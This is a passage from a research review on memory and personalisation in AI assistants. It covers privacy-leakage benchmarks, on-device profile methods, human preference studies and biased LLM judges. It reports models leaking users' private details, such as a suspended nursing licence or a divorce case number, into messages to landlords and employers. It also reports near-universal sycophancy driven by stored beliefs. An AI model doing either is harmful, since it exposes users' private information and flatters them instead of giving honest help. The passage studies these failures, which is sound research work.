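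Other identity information affects the form of the answer. Someone who is learning English may need common words and short sentences, and a blind user may need a description of a chart. In these cases, it is better to store the need than the group, for example "reads English at an intermediate level" rather than "comes from Brazil". If the model had only the user's nationality, it would have to guess their reading level and might simplify its English for a fluent speaker.

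Whether a trait is relevant depends on the task. In an example from the *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026), location matters for recommending local professional groups but not for drafting interview questions about someone's expertise. The choice of traits also matters when researchers use personas to predict survey answers, which *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes as one of the few consistent findings in that field.

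### Private details in messages to other people

A stored detail can be true and useful but still inappropriate in some settings. Suppose Mara tells her assistant about a medical condition to get help preparing for a doctor's appointment. If she later asks it to write to her landlord about the lease, the message shouldn't mention her condition. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity defines a privacy violation as a flow of information that breaks the norms of its setting.

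*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark based on this idea. It has ten invented people, each with an average of 147 personal details and about 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or explaining symptoms to a hospital. For each task, the model receives all of that person's details as memories and writes a message to the recipient. On average, a task requires about 7 details, while about 84 should stay private.

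GPT-5 decided which details belonged in which message, taking the roles of three kinds of people with different attitudes to privacy. The benchmark scores only the details on which all three agreed. It uses two measures:

violation = details revealed at least once where they should stay private / all details that should stay private in at least one task

completeness = necessary details included / all necessary details, averaged over tasks

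Each model wrote every message five times, and one leak in any of the five counted as a violation.

| Model | Violation | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

Some of the leaks were serious. In the examples from GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B, a landlord learned that the user's nursing licence had been suspended, a human resources department received a divorce case number, and an emergency room received details of a withheld bonus.

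The violation rate is not the share of messages that contain a leak. If the chance of revealing a particular detail is p each time, the chance of revealing it at least once in n messages is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the benchmark, the average detail should stay private in about 26 tasks, or 130 messages over five runs. A 0.22% chance of a leak per message would produce a violation rate of 25%, close to GPT-5's. With 84 private details at risk in each message, about one detail would leak every five or six messages. The true leak rate could be higher if some details leak much more easily than others.

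For the same reason, violations build up with use. With one message per task, GPT-5's rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. Counting all five runs together, it reached 25.1%. Adding private details to the memory also increased violations, without making the messages more complete.

GPT-5 often recognised the right subject but shared too much about it. When writing to a financial aid office, it included 81.7% of the necessary financial details and revealed 14.3% of the unnecessary ones. Prompts that put more emphasis on privacy reduced these leaks but also made GPT-5 leave out more of what the recipient needed. The trade-off is less clear between models, since GPT-5 did better than four of the others on both measures. Letting a Qwen3 model reason before it answered reduced leaks with almost no loss of completeness.

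The test's standard prompt told the models to consider the memories when writing a response, which may have encouraged leaks. The judge counted a detail only if the message stated it in full, so hints didn't count. GPT-5 had also supplied the labels it was tested against, which may have improved its score. Hannoon and colleagues add that a large part of the released dataset lacks labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

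Training may help more than prompting, but it isn't possible with a frozen model. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small Qwen3 model revealed about 26% of the private details after 48 tasks. It revealed less than 5% once it had been trained to judge what each context allows.

### Private details in unrelated answers

A detail can also turn up in an answer meant only for the user. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 500 cases, each with a request and 4 to 16 memories. In 200 cases, memories from one area of life could intrude on a request about another. Another 200 tested whether stored beliefs made the model too agreeable, and in the last 100 the model needed the memories to answer well.

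The median failure rates were 53% for intrusion, 97.8% for sycophancy and 16.5% for necessary memories. The table shows some of the individual results.

| Model | Intrusion | Sycophancy | Failure to use necessary memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0% | 59.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 88.0% | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 87.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 91.0% | 100% | 12.0% |

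These rates don't measure how often the problem occurs in ordinary use, because Pulipaka and colleagues searched for combinations of memories and requests that made models fail, then checked them on other models. In the first two columns, a case also counted as a failure if any of three answers was bad, while the last column is based on a single answer. The memories themselves caused much of the intrusion, since swapping them at random between cases cut the failure rate to between a half and a twelfth of its original level.

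The worst intrusions came from memories of education and formative experiences, which affected 61% of answers about health. Models also applied the user's traits to other people, much as an assistant might assume that Mara's colleagues are vegetarian because she is.

Filtering the memories produced the same kind of trade-off as in *CIMemories*. When the system passed on only memories above a set similarity to the request, the strictest setting reduced intrusion from 50% to 0% but raised the failure rate on necessary memories from 20% to 97%, because the model hardly ever received them. When a language model chose the memories instead, intrusion fell from 50% to 31% and failures to use necessary memories rose from 19% to 27%, but sycophancy hardly changed. Claude Opus 4.5 combined fairly low intrusion with almost perfect use of necessary memories, so a model can do well on both measures.

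### Keeping the profile on the user's device

The methods above all give the profile to the company that runs the model. Salemi and Zamani (2026), in *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation*, propose a way to avoid this, named P³. A large model on the company's server drafts the answer without the profile, and a small model on the user's own device adapts it as it is being written:

1. The server's model drafts ten tokens, using only the request and the answer so far.
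2. The device's model, which can also read relevant records from the profile, checks the tokens in order. It accepts a token if it considers that token at least 5% as probable as its own first choice.
3. If a token fails, the device substitutes its first choice and discards the rest of the draft. The server continues from there.

Suppose the server's draft for Mara begins "Roast a chicken", but after "Roast a" the device's model gives "chicken" a probability of 1% and "cauliflower" 40%. The ratio is 0.025, below the threshold of 0.05, so "cauliflower" replaces "chicken". The server then writes the rest of a cauliflower recipe without having seen Mara's records. Software also hides email addresses, phone numbers and similar identifiers from the server.

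Salemi and Zamani tested P³ on *LaMP-QA*, where an LLM judge scores answers from 0 to 1 by how well they cover what the user wanted to know.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Small model on the device, with profile | 0.395 | 0.535 |
| Large model on the server, no profile | 0.424 | 0.546 |
| P³ | 0.462 | 0.587 |
| Large model on the server, with profile | 0.492 | 0.640 |

P³ reached 90.3% to 95.7% of the large model's score with the profile, depending on the dataset and model. These percentages understate the loss in performance, because the large model already scored fairly well without any personal information. P³ kept 56% of the improvement from the profile with Qwen and 43% with Gemma.

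To measure privacy, the researchers had another model try to identify the user's profile among five similar ones. It succeeded 22.5% of the time from the request alone and 24% when it was also given the answer from P³. It guessed traits such as occupation or religion correctly in 55% of cases without the answer and 58.5% with it. Each test had 200 cases, so the increases were only three and seven cases, too few to measure the extra leakage precisely. The model was given only the request and the finished answer. A real server would also have data on which of its words the device had rejected, and replacing "chicken" with "cauliflower" strongly hints at Mara's diet.

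P³ averaged 23.6 seconds per answer with Qwen, including 4.9 seconds on the device. The experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, because commercial services for models such as GPT and Gemini don't let an outside program correct a draft midway and resume it. P³ protects the profile only from the company running the server. If Mara asks for a message to her landlord, the model on her device can still add her medical condition, which the landlord will then read.

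## Whether people prefer the personalised answers

Most of the results so far come from LLM judges, simulated users or comparisons with text a user once wrote. They don't show whether Mara would choose the personalised answer if she saw it next to an ordinary one. The most direct test is to show people answers to their own requests that are based on their own records.

### Answers with and without the user's memories

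*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports such a test with 87 people. Each participant ran a prompt in their own ChatGPT account to get a list of facts about themselves and a list of their recent requests. They could edit the facts, and they added events from the past month. For each request, the system retrieved nine memories. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 then wrote two answers, one with the memories in the prompt and one without. Participants saw both answers side by side, without being told which was which, and said which they would rather receive.

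The instructions for using the memories came in three versions. The conservative version told the model to use a memory only if it would meaningfully improve the answer. The ordinary version told it to work in relevant memories naturally. The aggressive version told it to look for connections to the user's life and mention memories explicitly.

| Instructions | Preferred the answer without memories | Preferred the answer with memories | About the same |
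|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 40.6% | 43.3% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary | 41.9% | 38.7% | 19.4% |
| Aggressive | 49.3% | 34.6% | 16.2% |

The table covers 821 comparisons. If they were split evenly among the three versions, the margin of error on each gap between the first two columns would be about 11 points. By that estimate, only the aggressive instructions made a clear difference, and they made the answers less popular.

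Preferences differed greatly between models, which the average doesn't show. With ordinary instructions, people preferred the memory version from Claude Opus 5 (48.1% to 36.5%) and GPT-5.2 (44.1% to 34.9%), but preferred the version without memory from Gemini 3.1 Pro (59.5% to 30.7%). The exact sizes of these differences are uncertain, because no weighted average of the three results gives the overall figures for ordinary instructions. The overall and per-model figures may come from different sets of comparisons.

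In one example, a participant had a presentation due the next afternoon and asked when to work on it. The memory version recommended starting at noon, when they were usually most productive. The other version suggested two blocks of work and a rehearsal, and asked what time it was. The participant judged the second answer much better. They didn't say why, but the first plan would not have helped if they had asked after noon.

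### Selected pairs and inconsistent choices

Each participant judged only the 15 pairs in which, according to an LLM's ranking, the memories had changed the answer most. (The main text mentions 100 candidates per person, but the prompt in the appendix asks for only 30 requests, so it is unclear how strict the selection was.) In everyday use, many pairs would be almost identical, so both the benefits and the harm would be smaller on average. The selection may also have favoured answers in which the model had forced the memories in, since those would differ most from the ordinary ones.

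Ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again three days later. They favoured the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better".

A simple model helps to interpret these rates. Suppose each person has a stable preference and reports it correctly with probability q. Ignoring ties, the two reports agree with probability

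q² + (1 − q)²

For 68% agreement, q is 0.8, since 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, so about one choice in five would go against the person's stable preference. Such errors pull the results towards an even split, so real preferences for and against memories may be somewhat stronger than the table shows.

### Traits inferred from real conversations

The participants in that study could correct the assistant's memories of them, but assistants often infer such memories without asking. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) examined how well this works. It split personalisation into three steps: extracting traits from past conversations, choosing the traits that matter for a new request, and using them in the answer.

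For the first step, Llama 3.3 70B listed the traits of 47 real users and 30 simulated users. The real users came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and the simulated users came from three benchmarks, including PrefEval and CUPID. Three annotators checked 1,983 traits against the conversations. The share they found uncertain or wrong was 22 percentage points higher for the real users than for the simulated users.

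GPT-5.4 then sorted 1,225 of the doubtful traits by what had gone wrong:

- In 53.9%, the model had overgeneralised. For example, it inferred that someone was learning French from one request for a translation.
- In 20.3%, the conversation didn't contain the evidence.
- In 16.1%, the model had mistaken the content of a task for a fact about the user. One user asked for a fictional cover letter, and the model recorded that the user had five years of experience in marketing.

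Benchmarks with simulated users hide this problem because their designers usually choose a preference first and then generate a conversation that reveals it. Real people try things once and ask on behalf of others. If Mara asked for a gluten-free cake recipe for a friend's birthday, a system could wrongly record that she avoids gluten.

Zhang and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on the annotators' verdicts so that it could flag doubtful traits. It caught 92.6% of those in the test data, but about 41% of the traits it flagged were sound. GPT-5.4 with an improved prompt caught 97.3%, but 54% of its flags were wrong. In a trial with 250 traits, sending the flagged ones back to the first model for revision raised the share that people accepted from 58% to more than 90%. Some of this gain may have come from vaguer wording. For example, "has asked for a French translation" is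 more likely to be true than "is learning French", but less useful.

### Which traits matter for a request

In the second step, three annotators and five models labelled 3,969 combinations of a trait and a request by whether the trait should affect the answer in any way. Each annotator labelled about 20% of the combinations "yes", while the models labelled 40% to 60% "yes".

The models also agreed with each other more than they agreed with people. The researchers measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

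κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement averaged 0.597 between two models, 0.426 between two people and 0.300 between a model and a person. If five LLM judges agree that Mara's job matters to her dinner request, that may be because they share the same bias.

Training again brought the results closer to human judgement. Before training, only 26.7% of the traits Qwen3-4B selected were ones most annotators considered relevant. This rose to 61.1% after reinforcement learning on the annotators' decisions. In one case, the untrained model selected a user's creativity as relevant to explaining the difference between a mode and a scale in music. The trained model did not, on the grounds that a basic definition should be the same for everybody.

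The training that brought this improvement also reduced the share of relevant traits that Qwen found, from 94.2% to 67.4%. That may be acceptable when the missed trait is a taste, but not when it is an allergy. The data also contained only 41 different requests, so the training might not carry over to other subjects. PairPref showed that even a relevant trait may not apply in the user's situation.

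### Personalised answers from carefully chosen traits

In the third step, the five models received only traits that most annotators had judged relevant, which removed most of the errors from the earlier steps. The same annotators compared each personalised answer with a generic one on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no preference and higher scores favoured the personalised answer.

They judged 54.6% of the personalised answers equal to or worse than the generic ones, but the average rating was 3.18, so the personalised answers were slightly ahead overall. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored a little above 3, while Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B scored below 3.

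The annotators judged on behalf of strangers, so they had to guess what each user wanted. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* avoided this problem, but it used selected pairs, and its memories were sometimes irrelevant. Despite their different weaknesses, both studies found an average benefit close to zero when models used personal information in the ordinary way.

### Why LLM judges give higher marks

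*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also tested whether automatic evaluators could predict the participants' choices. It used the 291 pairs in which someone had called one answer much better.

| Evaluator | Chose the answer with memories | Matched the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 45.0% | – |
| GPT-5.2 as judge | 67.2% | 58.1% |
| GPT-5.2 with written criteria | – | 59.6% |
| Skywork reward model, given the memories | 81.1% | 52.9% |
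| Skywork reward model, without the memories | 19.6% | 58.8% |
| Always choosing the answer without memories | 0% | 55.0% |
| Model trained on participants' choices | – | 72.8% |

The two Skywork rows come from the same reward model scoring the same answers. It chose the personalised version 19.6% of the time without the memories in its input and 81.1% of the time with them. An evaluator given a list of facts about Mara seems to score answers higher for repeating them, but Mara already knows those facts and only wants help with dinner.

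The model judges in the study by Zhang and colleagues also gave higher ratings than people did, with averages from 3.41 to 4.02, compared with 3.18 for people. Several open models gave higher marks to answers that mentioned a trait outright, with phrases such as "Given your interest in machine learning". Such mentions made almost no difference to people's ratings (0.03 points), and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked them down by 0.39. The models that mentioned traits most often in their own answers also tended to reward such mentions most as judges, although this comparison included only five models. A developer who uses the same model to write and grade answers could therefore mistake its habit of mentioning traits for successful personalisation.

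The judges' ratings correlated only weakly with those of human annotators, at 0.11 to 0.38. But the annotators' ratings had a correlation of only 0.325 with each other, so part of the disagreement reflects differences among the annotators themselves.

LLM judges do better when they are told what to look for. In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026), the judge and three volunteers all knew the preference that an answer should satisfy. The judge matched the volunteers' majority verdict on about 76% of single answers and 73% of tutoring conversations. Many benchmarks in this field measure only whether an answer follows a known preference, which is easier to judge than whether the user wants that preference followed for a given request.

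### What the trained model learned

The model that reached 72.8% is a short formula, and an LLM supplies some of its inputs. An LLM first read examples of participants' choices and proposed criteria that might explain them. Merging duplicates left 12 features, such as length, number of headings and unwarranted assumptions about the user. As in the earlier formula for Mara's recipes, each feature has a weight, and the weighted sum determines the probability that the user prefers the answer with memories.

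The researchers fitted the formula's weights on some participants and tested it on others. The largest weights were for headings (0.65) and length (0.57), followed by the relevance of the memories to the request (0.39). The formula predicted people's choices correctly 67.0% of the time using only general features of the answers, and 62.5% of the time using only features related to memory. People's choices therefore depended heavily on features that have little to do with personalisation, such as headings and length.

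The comparison with 55.0% also makes the trained model look better than it should. Participants favoured one version in 51.8% of GPT-5.2's pairs, 70.6% of Gemini's and 75.6% of Claude's. A rule that always picked the version people usually preferred from the model that wrote the pair would score about 64%. The trained model beats this rule by about nine points.

The paper describes 72.8% as close to the limit set by people's own consistency, which was 73.9% for strong preferences. Under the simple model above, 73.9% agreement between two reports means each report is right about 85% of the time. A perfect predictor could therefore reach about 85%, well above 72.8%. Zhang and colleagues' own reward models did less well, and their scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.3.

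### Real users and their simulated counterparts

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared real and simulated users in *PRISM-X*. They invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers for the PRISM dataset two years earlier. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which: a generic Llama, the same model fine-tuned on everyone's ratings, a version also adapted to that person's ratings, and a Llama with a description of the person in its prompt.

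After the first answer, people chose the individually fine-tuned model in 31.8% of trials, the one tuned on everyone's ratings in 28.5%, the generic model in 22.0% and the prompted one in 17.7%. The odds of choosing the prompted model were 0.80 times those of choosing the generic one.

Length could account for most of that gap. The prompted model's first answers averaged 262 characters, 44 fewer than the generic model's, and each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. The expected effect of the shorter answers is

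1 / 1.57^0.44 = 0.82

which is very close to 0.80. The models were also small and old by current standards, with 8 or 70 billion parameters, so the result says little about how well prompting works in today's assistants.

Kirk and colleagues then had GPT-4o simulate each participant, using the person's profile. The simulated users either read the participant's real conversations or held new ones with the four models, then ranked the models. The table shows how often the simulated users picked the same favourite as the real participants.

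| Who chose | Same favourite as the participant |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 25% |
| Simulated user, after new conversations | 32.3% |
| Simulated user, after reading the real conversations | 40.1% |
| Participant, judged by their own ratings | 68.8% |

Averaged over everyone, the simulated rankings correlated almost perfectly with the real ones (0.98 or higher). Simulation could therefore show which of these four models was more popular overall, but it predicted individual preferences poorly, and those matter more for personalisation.

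Some of the simulated users' errors were unrelated to taste. After new conversations, they ranked the first model in the list best 44.9% of the time and the last one best 7.2% of the time, whereas real people showed only a slight preference for the last position. The simulated users also flattered the models more (3.4 on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.2 for real people), avoided subjects such as abortion, and kept repeating details from their profiles, which makes it easy for a model to personalise. Kirk and colleagues note that newer simulation methods may do better than a prompted GPT-4o.

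### Using a personalised assistant for longer

A comparison of two answers could miss benefits that develop over time. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. The chatbot had summaries of the earlier conversations for one group, a persona based on a long questionnaire for another, and no personal information for a third.

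People rated the two personalised chatbots 0.67 and 0.79 standard deviations higher for knowing and adapting to them. But the groups didn't differ in how useful, competent or appropriate they found the chatbot, or how close they felt to it.

After the first conversation, both personalised groups were less inclined to follow the advice, by 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations. The chatbot with memory had no earlier conversations to draw on, so it differed from the ordinary one only in its instructions to personalise. Those instructions may have put people off. Jain and colleagues raised a similar possibility about excessive approval.

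*MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) followed 40 people who used an AI diary companion for four months. Each session used one of seven memory systems, from a short summary of past conversations to that summary plus the full history. With the full history, the model's accuracy on standard memory tests rose from 19.7% to 70.1%, but satisfaction stayed the same. Since every system included the summary, the result applies only to memory added to the summary.

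This is partly because people seldom needed the extra memory. Sumida and colleagues found only 72 moments in 1,872 sessions when a user clearly referred to an earlier conversation. In 48 such sessions with usable ratings, satisfaction was 0.56 standard deviations higher when the model's reply picked up the reference. The model often failed to do this even with the full history. For example, one user planned to relax with music that the model had recommended. The model wished them a peaceful moment without naming any of the music, although it could list the artists when asked directly.

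Unprompted reminders brought no measurable benefit. In the eight rated cases where they came at a bad moment, satisfaction was about half a standard deviation below the user's average. The numbers are small, and the replies may not have caused the ratings, but the results suggest that an assistant should usually let the user bring up the past.

### Studies that found a clear benefit

Several studies found that people prefer personalised answers, but most of these studies did not address the hardest part of the problem, which is working out whether an old preference applies to a new request.

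In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), 28 volunteers made 15 choices between pairs of answers. The system used these choices to learn their preferences and adapt GPT-4o's answers to 15 more prompts. The volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) also found benefits in a test with 960 people, who answered a few questions about food or images before judging the results. In both studies, as in FSPO, the preferences came from recent, deliberate choices about the same kind of thing as the test. For FSPO, Singh and colleagues also kept the answers to a similar length.

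People seem to like telling a system their preferences directly. Participants in *PRISM-X* gave methods based on their explicit ratings or stated preferences an average acceptability score of 74.2 out of 100, compared with 52.5 for methods that infer preferences from information such as demographics or chat history.

*MultiSessionCollab* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) tested a memory designed to learn how a user wants an assistant to interact, for example by ending its answers with the key points. Nineteen people completed three sessions of coding, writing or problem-solving with the assistant. The memory improved the collaboration, and participants found the assistant more personal and proactive. They also reported that preferences did not always transfer well from one kind of task to another.

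In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), people preferred a personalised assistant's response in 62% of comparisons. They liked the assistant to ask before acting and to give the amount of detail they wanted. Such preferences apply to many more requests than a specific taste, such as a liking for chickpeas.

A stored preference can only help if the assistant has it when making the relevant decision. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested whether assistants could choose the right way to interact with a user, such as how often to contact them unprompted. They chose correctly 49.6% of the time without memory and 59.2% with memories kept in files. In one case, all four memory systems had stored a user's objection to an unwanted reminder, but only the file-based system gave it to the assistant before the next decision.

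A chatbot's memory can also include facts that users don't know about themselves. The chatbot in *MEM-STRESS* (2026) remembered measurements from a wearable device and used them in conversations about stress. Of the people who used this version, 40.7% praised its memory or use of data, and one learned that poor sleep was behind their daily stress. Mara could easily tell an assistant that she is a vegetarian nurse, but she would find it much harder to describe how her sleep changes after a week of night shifts.
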